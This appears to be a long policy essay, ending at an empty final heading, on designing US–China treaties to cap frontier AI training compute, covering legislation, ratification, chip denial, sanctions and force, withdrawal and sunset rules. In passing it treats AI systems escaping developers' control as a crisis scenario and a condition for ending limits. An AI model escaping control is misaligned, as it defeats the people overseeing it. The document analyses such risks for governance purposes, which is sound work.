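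David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it, according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026). The objection has some force, since large companies can afford assessments and resident evaluators more easily than small ones can. It is weaker against a cap on compute, which would hurt the largest developers most because only they can afford runs far above it.

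Congress is considering whether to create a regulator that could block dangerous AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three proposals for one, none of which is law. Each would place the regulator in the Commerce Department.

| Proposal | Main feature | Use for an international agreement |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Creates a regulator that could grow |
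| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Approval before an advanced model is released | Too late for a cap on training, since the run is over by then |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Evaluators inside companies; government can limit how fast capabilities grow | Closest to what a cap or a pause needs |

Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months. In that time, training methods would improve about fivefold if they improve threefold a year, and about 32-fold if they improve tenfold a year. A compute treaty that waited for the law would need a correspondingly lower cap, or a special provision that took effect sooner.

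Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that this made strong AI legislation much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. Congress could override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each house.

China may find it easier to give orders to its companies. Its economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system (ifeng, *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*, November 2026). But Beijing would still depend on local officials, who sometimes protect successful firms from national rules.

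### Getting an agreement approved

Treaties are hard to approve in the United States because two thirds of the senators voting have to consent. The Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5 in 1988 and the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 to 26 in 1997. It rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 to 48 in 1999. New START passed by 71 to 26 in 2010, only six votes more than it needed. A treaty on AI would need votes from both parties, whichever party controlled the Senate.

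| Legal form | Approval needed | Earlier example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two thirds of senators voting | INF Treaty | A third of the Senate can block it |
| Agreement approved by Congress | Majorities in both houses and the president's signature | SALT I | Opponents can usually force a 60-vote test in the Senate |
| Executive agreement | The president | American entry into the Paris Agreement | A later president can leave; regulators gain no new powers |
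| Political commitment | None required by the Constitution | The 2015 Iran deal | Not legally binding |

The president may not be free to choose the easiest form of agreement. A 1961 law bars the executive branch from limiting American armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way except by treaty or with the authority of Congress. Lawyers could argue over whether a cap on AI training falls under that law. Either way, a cap would need legislation, because a president's promise to China would not give any agency the power to stop a private company's training run.

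An agreement approved by Congress looks like the most practical form for a narrow treaty, because one bill could approve the limit and give a regulator the power to enforce it. Congress also approved the SALT I interim agreement, which was temporary, as a fixed cap is likely to be. An emergency regime could use the same form, but its supporters would have to persuade Congress to approve a pause that outside experts could trigger at an unknown date. Members might insist on another vote before the pause began, which would bring back the delay that advance approval was meant to prevent.

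Public opinion is broadly favourable to an agreement. Most American adults think AI is developing too fast, according to an AP-NORC poll (October 2026). But much of the public's concern is about other things. Polls cited in 观察者网's June report found strong opposition to data centres because of jobs, safety, water use and electricity prices. In the midterm campaign, candidates of both parties attacked data centres over utility bills and chatbots over harm to children, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026). Transformer found that AI didn't seem to decide many votes outside local contests. Senators would probably not suffer politically for supporting an AI treaty, but few would lose their seats for opposing one.

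### The argument for preparing for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that better summits won't break the deadlock. They argue that binding rules may become possible only after a crisis, when doing nothing would be too damaging for governments. Leaders then face new risks, opponents find it harder to block decisions, and the public pays attention. The opportunity is brief, so governments that want good rules have to prepare them beforehand.

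In their account, the outcome depends on four things. People must see the event as a shared threat, not an isolated failure. Someone others accept as legitimate must be able to make decisions quickly. Institutions that can carry out those decisions must already exist, and the main powers must have reasons to keep the new rules after the shock passes. They base this mainly on three crises.

| Crisis | Harm | Immediate response | International rules afterwards |
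|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Over $2 trillion in lost asset value | Central banks and finance ministries coordinated rescues | The Financial Stability Board and stricter capital rules for banks |
| WannaCry cyberattack, 2017 | Over 200,000 infected computers in a day; about $8 billion | Companies and national cyber agencies shared information informally | Very little |
| COVID-19 pandemic | Over 7 million recorded deaths, and perhaps 19 to 36 million in all | Governments followed separate national policies | A pandemic agreement in 2025, without the United States |

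Wilkinson and colleagues' best example of success is the financial crisis. It hit all the major economies at once, experts understood how it spread, and the central banks and the G20 already existed. One of the reforms resembles a trigger for an emergency regime. Regulators score the world's largest banks, and any bank that scores above a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and must hold more capital. But poorer countries had little say in the new rules, and Wilkinson and colleagues expect countries that are unprepared for an AI crisis to have rules imposed on them too.

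WannaCry, malicious software that locked computers and demanded payment, badly disrupted British hospitals. A lone researcher halted it the same evening by registering a web address. Britain then centralised its response to cyberattacks, but no international body had the authority or procedures to do more. Wilkinson and colleagues say the attack helped governments clarify that hospitals are off limits, though they acknowledge in a footnote that governments had drafted the relevant norms two years earlier, in 2015.

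The pandemic did far more harm than the financial crisis or WannaCry, yet governments coordinated poorly, so a larger disaster evidently does not guarantee a better agreement. Three cases cannot establish what does, particularly since Wilkinson and colleagues chose them partly for the variety of the responses. They take the financial crisis as evidence that broad shocks offer the best prospects for comprehensive rules, and WannaCry as evidence that responses to narrow technical shocks are easier to coordinate. Both could be true if narrow crises mainly improve national agencies and only shared crises produce international rules.

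An AI crisis might not be shared in that way. If hackers used a Chinese model to shut down American hospitals, the public might demand retaliation instead of a treaty. Bessent already complains that Chinese models are being used in cyberattacks. But an AI system that escaped its developers' control and harmed both countries would give them a common problem, if both believed the same account of the incident. The incident channel could help both sides agree on what happened if officials had practised using it.

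A crisis could convince leaders of the danger and make winning look less attractive, but it would leave several of the conditions unmet. It would not create a chip register, and it might make inspection harder to accept if each side suspected the other of causing the disaster. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore want governments to draft treaty texts in advance, give AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies, develop tools for shutting models down and build private channels between experts. MacAskill's convention relies on much the same preparation, although he wants the convention to begin before a disaster.

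### The argument for small steps now

Scher and colleagues think the first unmistakable disaster could leave no chance to act afterwards, so a plan that relies on a crisis may fail in the case that matters most. Others think a crisis could produce rules but expect them to be bad. For example, the Security Council's hurried counter-terrorism law still has no end date, and the conventions adopted after Chernobyl left rules for operating reactors safely to a later treaty.

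Modest agreements can also build habits that personal warmth between leaders cannot. Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, told the Associated Press that the September summit's emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management could make stability "more durable and institutionalized". Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, says the governments may want to start with something relatively easy because early results build trust. Chen was talking about farm trade, which he considers much simpler than AI and chip controls.

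Small steps can also replace larger ones, as the 1963 test ban may have done. Twice-yearly talks that changed nothing could let both governments say they were dealing with AI. Drafters can judge a step by whether it helps meet one of the five conditions. Defining a reportable incident, creating a national chip register, or passing a law that lets regulators stop a training run would each help. These steps would also be useful after a crisis, so governments can take them without first deciding which side is right.

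Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, doubts that either approach will soon produce a treaty, because the large powers lack incentives to make one. Wilkinson and colleagues cite his view that coalitions based on shared economic interests may eventually be stronger than those based on shared values. They have in mind Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain group. Such a group might control many of the chips, but it would not bind China.

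Events since May mostly support Leicht. Neither the United States nor China has accepted a limit on its own AI training or let the other inspect anything. The main restrictions Washington has adopted, on chip exports and remote access, fall on China. His view fits less well with events inside the United States, where company leaders have asked for binding rules and several members of Congress have drafted them. Incentives can change when voters, employees or companies change what they want, even if the rivalry between the two countries continues.

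Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe, but that competition makes it very difficult "to take aggressive action together". Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. A published list of the incidents that each side must report would be only slight evidence against Leicht's view, because both sides would give up little by agreeing to it. An exchange of chip counts, even for a few civilian data centres, would be much stronger evidence.

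## Keeping states in: benefits, penalties, withdrawal and an end date

A government's reasons for signing an AI agreement may not last. A new leader may doubt the danger, a rival outside the agreement may catch up, or companies may complain that they are losing business. Drafters therefore have to give members reasons to stay and decide what happens to a state that breaks the rules or leaves. They also have to plan how the agreement will end, since its limits will have no purpose once developers can build advanced AI safely.

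### What members gain and outsiders lose

For the United States and China, the main benefit of membership is that the other country stops too. Smaller states need other reasons to join. The International Atomic Energy Agency offered help with reactors in return for inspections, and MIRI proposes a similar bargain for countries with few chips. These countries could use the coalition's supervised computing clusters for socially beneficial work and get technical help from richer members. The founders would do much of the early monitoring, when there are more outsiders to watch and fewer members to share the cost.

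States outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. Members would also refuse to import AI services from those states, because foreign companies that ignored the limits could otherwise undercut companies that obeyed them. Researchers are harder to keep in than chips, so MIRI's proposal would make it illegal for members' citizens to do or assist banned research anywhere. A researcher who moved to an outside state would still risk arrest. The coalition would also fund jobs in safer research, which would make researchers more expensive to recruit.

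### Denying chips to states without certified regulation

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes four institutions that use access to chips as the reward for good regulation:

1. National regulators would assess the largest training runs in their own countries.
2. An International AI Agency would agree common safeguards and check that national regulators apply them.
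3. A Secure Chips Agreement would deny advanced chips to states that the agency had not certified.
4. A partnership of the United States, its allies and leading companies would carry out the largest training runs itself. Belfield considers this safer and more legitimate than leaving them to companies or to one government, but also the hardest to achieve.

The Secure Chips Agreement copies the Non-Proliferation Treaty's rule that members may export nuclear material only to places under international safeguards. It would grow out of the export controls that the United States introduced in October 2022. Members would first register advanced chips, then hold each recorded owner responsible for any that went missing, and then require security features in new chips. They would not withhold chips from states outside the agency until the fourth phase. A state that later met the standard could resume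 imports.

Belfield expects chip denial to work because advanced chips become outdated within a few years, so no country can stockpile enough to keep up with the leaders. This is a good argument about commercial competition but a weaker one about danger. By the conversion rule, an outsider with 10,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours and match the largest runs of 2025 in about 19 months. After three years, even if half its chips had failed, it could match those 2025 runs in six weeks if methods had improved threefold a year, or in about nine months if they had improved 1.6-fold a year. Chip denial therefore works much better if members also stop publishing improved training methods.

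Belfield discusses several objections to denial. It encourages smuggling and gives excluded states a reason to build their own chip industry. It also divides the world into states that may have a technology and those that may not, a common complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Large chip buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it. In 2024 Belfield could answer that smuggling was small and that a rival supply chain was years or decades away. The answer about smuggling looks weak now that Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute.

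### Certifying countries, as aviation does

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes restricting trade in AI products as well as chips, using aviation as a model. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each government oversees its airlines, but it cannot ground a plane. If a government falls short, the American regulator can bar that country's airlines, and China and the European Union have related rules. Ports can similarly detain or turn away ships from states that fail to meet international standards.

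An International AI Organization would certify countries. To qualify, a government might have to license training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the companies that conduct them and data centres with more than 1,000 AI chips. The country's own regulator would deal with the companies, so foreigners would not learn most of their secrets. Small states could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them. Members would ban imports of products that relied on AI from uncertified countries and refuse to export chips to those countries.

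The scheme covers only civilian AI. A government could move a large training run to a military data centre without losing its certificate, so certification alone could not enforce a compute cap. Import bans would also be harder to apply than landing bans, because airport staff know which airline is landing, while customs officers cannot easily tell whether an uncertified model helped to design a machine part. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods.

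Trade bans often fail because each government hopes that others will bear the cost of imposing them. To prevent this, Trager and colleagues suggest requiring countries to write the bans into their own law before they can be certified. Enforcement would then be automatic, and a government would have to act to avoid it. However, if one large market left, others could follow.

A simple model shows why. Let m be the share of a country's AI trade that is with certified countries, and c the cost of compliance as a share of that trade. If every certified country must boycott every uncertified one, a member keeps m and pays c, while a country that leaves keeps only 1 − m. It gains by staying if

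m > (1 + c) ÷ 2

If compliance costs 10% of the trade, a country gains by staying only if m, the members' share of its trade, exceeds 55%. Suppose m is 65% and then a market worth 20 percentage points leaves. The share falls to 45%, so the country does better to leave too, which reduces m for everyone else. Without compulsory boycotts, a certified country can trade with everyone, so it gains by staying as long as the countries that choose to ban uncertified products account for more than 10% of its trade. Compulsory boycotts therefore make a large group more stable but a shrinking one less stable. Drafters could bring the boycott rule into force only once the members included most of the world's AI market, and suspend it if their share fell too far.

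### Can an agreement succeed without everyone?

MIRI argues that countries outside a halt could not do much without chips, which depend on a handful of suppliers. It is responding to critics who often say that a halt only hands the lead to whoever refuses to join. If the United States, China and their close allies joined, MIRI thinks it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to produce the best AI hardware. Members would also check that outsiders were not remotely renting members' own data centres, and the chips outsiders already owned would gradually wear out.

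This argument depends heavily on China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the limits on others, the next country would probably need a couple of years. A coalition that included China would therefore probably have some time to win over the remaining states. Belfield thinks an agency made up of American allies is more likely, and it would have to rely on denying chips to China.

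China's own chipmakers make denial less effective each year. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market as Nvidia* (Deng, 2026) reported in June that the two companies were set to dominate the country's market for AI servers. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* cites analysts who expect domestic products to take nearly all of it. But these are forecasts of market share, and 90% of a market that foreign suppliers have left could still be a modest number of chips.

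China's chips are improving too. According to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), Huawei plans to sell its Ascend 960 chips from 2027 and is developing its own memory, although it still trails Nvidia's best products. China probably could not quickly replace the whole foreign supply chain, as MIRI argues, but it doesn't need to do so to break a compute cap. At the end of 2025 it had about two million H100-equivalents, and one twentieth of them could match that year's largest training run in 58 days.

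China's progress also makes access to Nvidia chips a weaker reason for it to join, while increasing the coalition's need for its help. The Straits Times reports that Huawei is exploring sales in countries such as Malaysia and Egypt. If it sells there freely, a Western ban will not keep those countries from getting chips. A compute treaty can probably work with some holdouts, but only if every country that makes AI chips in large numbers joins.

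### Penalties, from sanctions to force

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a state accused of a breach has five days to explain itself. The council can then require closer monitoring, order the state to give up chips or call for sanctions. It can also send inspectors to a suspected site, and the host must admit them within 24 hours. If the council waited for the explanation before sending inspectors, six days could pass before they got in, long enough for about 1,900 hidden H100s to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

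A more serious weakness is that the council must approve each of these challenge inspections by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto inspections of their own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its executive council vote against it. With a council of two, the equivalent rule would let either government order an inspection, up to the draft's limit of twenty per country each year.

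The draft lists penalties of increasing severity for a state that keeps working towards superintelligence. Members would normally begin with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage a project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. Any member with credible evidence could do this without prior approval, against members or outsiders. It would have to publish its reasons, limit the harm to civilians and stop once the threat had ended. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the action afterwards.

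Scher and colleagues explicitly include the use of force because they think deterrence works better when everyone knows the consequences. They cite precedents such as Stuxnet, a cyberattack that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors. They also hope that written conditions for using force will prevent abuse.

The conditions are weaker than they look. The United States or China could block a finding against itself when the council reviewed an attack. A state outside the treaty has not promised not to retaliate, and a member that considers itself innocent may retaliate anyway. The draft bases pre-emptive force on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and called it self-defence, the Security Council unanimously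 condemned the attack. The Charter also prevails over other treaties, so members could not make such attacks lawful by agreeing to them.

Force is hardest to use against the states where the danger is greatest. An attack on an American or Chinese data centre could start a war between nuclear powers, while the states that others could safely attack have few chips. MIRI also notes that if members doubt they can stop a forbidden project, they may abandon the agreement and join the race.

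A treaty could impose moderate sanctions automatically once inspectors confirm a breach, and leave any use of force to the Security Council. Because China and the United States can veto the Council's decisions, there would be no lawful way to use force against either of them or a state that either one protects. The draft's wording would not provide one either, and that wording could encourage a government to act on a mistaken accusation.

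### How states leave

States can usually leave a treaty after giving notice. The treaties in Finke's survey have widely different rules for withdrawal by a single member, and none of them specify when the whole agreement should end.

| Agreement | Planned duration | Notice to leave | Who has used the exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Until at least the end of 1936 | 2 years | Japan, in 1934 |
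| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 25 years, later made indefinite | 3 months | North Korea, disputed |
| ABM Treaty | Unlimited | 6 months | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Unlimited | 3 months | Nobody |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | No end date | 1 year, after the first 4 years | Nobody |
| New START | 10 years, plus up to 5 | 3 months | Nobody, though Russia suspended participation |
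| Paris Agreement | No end date | 1 year, after the first 3 years | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Unlimited | 12 months | Nobody |

Finke recommends that an AI agreement require four months' notice of withdrawal. The reasoning considers a state outside the agreement that was far behind but has acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit and begins to build a data centre. Members would want to be free to respond before it overtakes them. The fastest planned construction time for a data centre of about one gigawatt is twelve months, but one company completed a leading facility in about four, so members should be able to leave within four months. This is fairly short by past standards, since 72% of the 86 agreements in an earlier study required at least as much notice.

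The calculation assumes a limit so high that reaching it takes a large new building. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, the outsider could finish a run of that size in 90 days with 130 chips in an existing building. No practical notice period would then protect members, so they would need to detect the purchase of the chips.

The notice period also has to protect the members that stay. A departing government with 100,000 H100s could exceed a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP within hours of leaving, so the others would have only the notice period to persuade it to stay or to prepare. Scher and colleagues would give them twelve months. During that time, the departing state would have to hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. It would remain subject to protective actions after it left.

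North Korea shows how hard it is to hold a state to such terms. It announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993, then suspended the withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the withdrawal, citing American hostility and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency, and argued that it needed to give only one more day's notice. Many members have never accepted that it left, and the United States still considers it in violation. The Security Council imposed sanctions after North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, but they did not stop the programme.

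Whether North Korea had legally left the Non-Proliferation Treaty made little practical difference, because it had built up its nuclear programme while a member and kept all of it when it announced its withdrawal. Requiring states to surrender their chips when they withdraw would address this problem, but a government that has decided to race is unlikely to comply, and the United States and China might both refuse to sign a treaty with such a heavy penalty for leaving.

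Scher and colleagues mention three stronger measures. American and Chinese officials could install switches that would permanently shut down each other's clusters, chips could need regular approval from several governments, or members could put their main data centres in third countries that could seize them. Each would work without the departing state's consent. They would also let a rival cripple a country's AI industry during an unrelated dispute, which may be why the draft leaves them out. Starting with a few jointly controlled data centres would at least limit what either side could lose.

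### Deciding when the limits should end

A compute limit can also end because it has succeeded. Finke proposes four tests for the relaxation conditions that would raise it, in order of importance:

- *Accuracy*: the condition should show whether the danger has really fallen, even if companies try to meet it without making AI safer.
- *Preservation of sovereignty*: governments should keep enough control to accept the agreement and stay in it.
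- *Verifiability*: everyone should be able to tell whether the condition holds.
- *Precedent*: similar conditions should have worked before.

No option does well on all four.

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None specified | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| A member withdraws over extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
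| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A new body sets the conditions later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

These ratings are Finke's own judgement, and some are debatable. For example, an absence of incidents may be easy to verify, but it shows only that today's models are safe enough. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents on purpose. Progress on safety is closer to what governments need to know, but researchers do not agree on how to measure it. A panel of experts could decide whether to lift the limits, but its members might weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the governments they advise.

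Finke therefore recommends a fixed term of five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for lifting the restrictions. These would have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. Governments would then vote on the conditions. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The precedent is the protection of the ozone layer, for which states signed a general convention in 1985 and agreed on specific restrictions two years later. With AI, states would agree on the restrictions first and the conditions for lifting them later.

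If methods improved threefold a year, after seven years a run at an unchanged limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would match one of about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP today, close to the estimated size of the largest runs of 2026. The new body would therefore also need the power to propose lower limits. Finke acknowledges that developers who expected the agreement to lapse could spend the five years preparing to race.

### What happens if governments disagree

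The draft by Scher and colleagues has no end date. It calls for a review every three years and suggests lifting the limits once researchers have a record of solving alignment problems over several years, governments can control misuse, and a cautious, globally monitored AI project exists. The choice between these conditions and a fixed term matters most when governments disagree about how much danger remains.

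| Proposal | What happens without agreement | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues: unlimited duration | The cap stays | Limits continue after the danger has passed |
| Finke: five years, with a possible two-year extension | The cap ends | Limits lapse while the danger remains |
| MacAskill: a one-month pause | The pause ends | Companies resume with no treaty in place |

A cap with no end date lets any government that benefits from it veto its removal. That government could claim to be waiting for better safety research while it enjoyed an advantage in weapons or industry that AI might otherwise erode. Meanwhile, the world would miss out on medical and economic progress that safer AI could have brought. With a fixed term, however, a government that wants to race only has to refuse an extension. Given a risk of extinction, ending the cap too early is a worse mistake than keeping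 it too long, but a government that doubts the risk will not agree to be bound indefinitely.

As a compromise, the agreement could raise the cap in steps instead of ending it all at once. If governments disagreed after five years, the cap might triple, with closer inspection of the larger runs, and stay there until the next vote. Finke also envisages gradual increases, though only after the conditions are met. An automatic increase would be riskier, but it would give impatient governments a reason to stay.

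An emergency regime has less time to correct a mistake. If the delegates reach no agreement within a month, the pause ends just after the panel has told every government that powerful AI is near. If they can extend the pause too easily, the regime's powers may outlast the danger, as emergency powers often do.

Under an emergency regime with a four-month notice period and a one-month pause, a member that gave notice after an emergency was declared would remain bound throughout the pause. But a government that expected an emergency could give notice early enough to be free to race ahead when the pause began. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons offers a possible solution. If a member is involved in an armed conflict when its notice expires, it remains bound until the conflict ends. An AI agreement could similarly keep a departing member bound if the panel declared an emergency during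 its notice period. This rule would need a time limit, because otherwise other members could keep a government bound indefinitely by refusing to declare the emergency over.

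## Combining the two designs, and testing the choice on three scenarios

Drafters can avoid choosing one design outright by building a treaty in stages, signing a general convention and adding protocols to it, putting an emergency clause into a narrow treaty, writing texts for later use, or leaving the work to several bodies. Each method postpones part of the choice between the two designs and can fail when that choice comes up again.

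### Building a treaty in stages

An appendix to the draft by Scher and colleagues describes six stages that could lead to their agreement. They call this a hypothetical scenario and don't recommend it.

1. *First transparency.* The American and Chinese leaders sign a joint declaration. They rule out certain uses of AI and promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. Each country starts tracking chips, makes limited declarations and pays for research on verification.
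2. *Communication.* Senior AI and cybersecurity officials get a secure line to each other. Every year the governments confidentially disclose what their most consequential AI systems can do, what hardware these run on and where their data centres are. They also give notice of very large training runs.
3. *Commitments.* The two countries lead negotiations on the compute cap, the chip controls and the research limits, and test ways to check how chips are used.
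4. *The agreement.* The full treaty takes effect.
5. *Preparation.* Governments and researchers use the time to work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), misuse and economic disruption.
6. *Superintelligence.* The world applies those solutions and builds it safely.

Staging lets each government see whether the other keeps small promises before it makes large ones. The United States and China have taken pieces of the first two stages out of order. They have agreed on a channel for AI incidents, which resembles the second stage, but neither has declared any chips to the other. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that the American proposal for the channel left out chip export controls. Two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would follow an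 alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The process could easily stall in the first two stages. Neither requires a company to give up a training run, so a government could stay in them for years and still claim progress. Three steps separate a first declaration from the full agreement. If each independently had a 70% chance of success, the chance of all three succeeding would be about 34%. The method relies on success at one step making the next more likely, which would raise that chance. Delay would also mean that the cap had to start lower to be equally strict. If the first three stages took a year each, it would have to start 27 times lower with methods improving threefold a year, and a thousand times lower with methods improving tenfold. Drafters could give each stage a start date and let a government suspend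 its own earlier concessions if the other missed it.

### A general convention followed by protocols

The ozone treaties are the best-known success of this method. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 required states to do little more than cooperate on research and share information. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to freeze use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals at 1986 levels and then halve it by 1999. They tightened the schedule in 1990 and again in 1992, when they agreed that rich countries would stop producing those chemicals by 1996.

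The protocol's method for tightening limits would be useful for a compute cap. Two thirds of the members, including majorities of both richer and poorer countries, can vote to cut an existing limit, and the cut then binds every member without new ratification. The United States and China would be unlikely to let others outvote them on AI, but they could agree that a lower cap takes effect unless both object.

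Ozone was an easier problem, though, because a few companies made most of the chemicals and the largest producer, DuPont, expected to sell substitutes. For AI developers, the obvious substitute for compute is better training methods, which would bring back the danger the cap was meant to prevent.

Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) propose a similar structure for AI in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. States would first agree on broad aims: sharing AI's benefits, reducing its global risks and making legitimate decisions about its future. To speed up agreement, the convention might create only a regular conference of members and leave other institutions to the protocols. The paper lists nine possible protocols, on subjects from access to AI tools to military use, and puts public safety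 first.

The safety protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers by risk. The lowest tier would need no common rules, and the next would need a licence. Only a joint international laboratory could develop systems in the third tier, and nobody could develop those in the fourth until better safeguards existed. A scientific commission would assess the risks, and a political council would set the thresholds. If AI progressed slowly and safety research went well, national licensing would cover almost everything. If AI progressed quickly and nobody knew how to control it, even the joint laboratory would not train the most powerful models. The protocol would become stricter in an emergency without requiring a formal declaration.

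Its weakness is that someone has to measure the risk. Cass-Beggs and colleagues mention a possible guide from nuclear power, where plants typically have to keep the chance of severe core damage below one in 10,000 per year. They also suggest relying on the most cautious of the reasonable estimates. Many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%. Spread over twenty years, that is about 0.5% a year, which is fifty times the nuclear limit and for a far worse outcome. A council that took both suggestions literally would have to ban frontier development at once, so the dispute over a compute cap would become a dispute over the tiers.

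Some general conventions never gain the protocols they need. The UN climate convention of 1992 led to the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but the United States never ratified it, and the protocol set no emission limits for China. The 1980 convention on inhumane weapons gained a protocol in 1995 that banned blinding lasers before any army had used them widely. But talks on autonomous weapons under the same convention began in 2014 and had produced no protocol ten years later.

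An AI convention would also struggle to get the United States to sign. Trump opposes global regulation of AI, while EconoTimes reports that Xi called for shared rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai in July. A convention negotiated now could easily begin without the United States, which has most of the chips.

### An emergency clause that waits

A narrow treaty can set an everyday limit and include a clause that brings in stronger measures after a trigger. The European Union has a comparable law for refugees, adopted in 2001 after the wars in the former Yugoslavia to give quick protection to large numbers of people fleeing a conflict. Italy and Malta failed to get it activated in 2011. Ministers first activated it in March 2022, eight days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which let millions of Ukrainians stay without waiting for individual asylum decisions.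 Such a clause can therefore work after two decades of disuse, but only if the governments that have to activate it want to.

An emergency clause can also loosen a limit. The London Naval Treaty of 1936 limited battleship guns to 14 inches, but allowed 16 inches if Japan had not accepted the limit by April 1937. Japan refused, and the limit rose. A similar clause could raise a compute cap if a state outside the treaty was about to exceed it. Governments would find such a treaty easier to sign, but one reckless state could then release everyone else from the original cap.

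The main risk is that governments reject the whole treaty because of the clause. They will ask how often a false alarm would stop their companies. If benchmarks gave a false alarm in 10% of quiet quarters, five quiet years would bring two false alarms on average. If each caused an automatic one-month pause, companies would lose two months. If a panel rejected nine in ten of those alarms, the expected loss would fall to about six days, but the panel might also reject a real alarm.

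Drafters could put the clause in a separate protocol, so that a government could refuse it and still accept the cap. But the leading country would probably be the one to refuse, and a pause without that country would be of little use.

### Ready-made texts

Writing a treaty in advance takes little work and commits nobody. Miotti and Wasil took principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher and colleagues borrowed the ABM Treaty's wording on satellites and other national means of verification. They also cut the chemical convention's limit for answering an accusation from ten days to five, because AI develops faster.

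Drafting early also exposes problems in the treaties used as precedents. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* finds the language of the blinding-laser protocol too weak, because it forbids armies to use such lasers but does not try to stop anyone from making one by accident. The AI draft therefore forbids activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence. This closes the gap, but negotiators would have to decide which research the phrase covers.

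Agreements drafted in advance go out of date quickly. The Scher draft leaves existing models in use, and the case for doing so has already weakened since 2025. A draft also needs a government willing to propose it. Officials who had helped revise one each year would know its weak points and might be quicker to defend it in a crisis.

### Several bodies with no centre

Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, expect governments to form a "regime complex" rather than settle on one institution. A regime complex is a set of overlapping arrangements with different members and no single body in charge. Climate policy already works this way, through UN treaties, a scientific panel, development banks, groups of large economies and networks of cities.

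Klein and Patrick give three reasons why this suits AI. Different bodies can work on science, standards, access and security at the same time. Membership can vary, with China in some arrangements and only American allies in others. Bodies can also begin with voluntary principles, without waiting for a treaty. The disadvantages are that nobody fills the gaps between bodies or holds governments to account, and that a dissatisfied country can move to a friendlier forum or found its own. They point to cyberspace, where quarrels between the major powers left governance badly fragmented.

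Some overlap between bodies does little harm when they share evidence or set test standards. Gaps matter more for a compute cap, because a developer could evade it with one large data centre that no inspector covers. Overlapping bodies could provide evidence and expertise to support a cap, but one inspectorate would still have to keep the register.

### A mixture that could work

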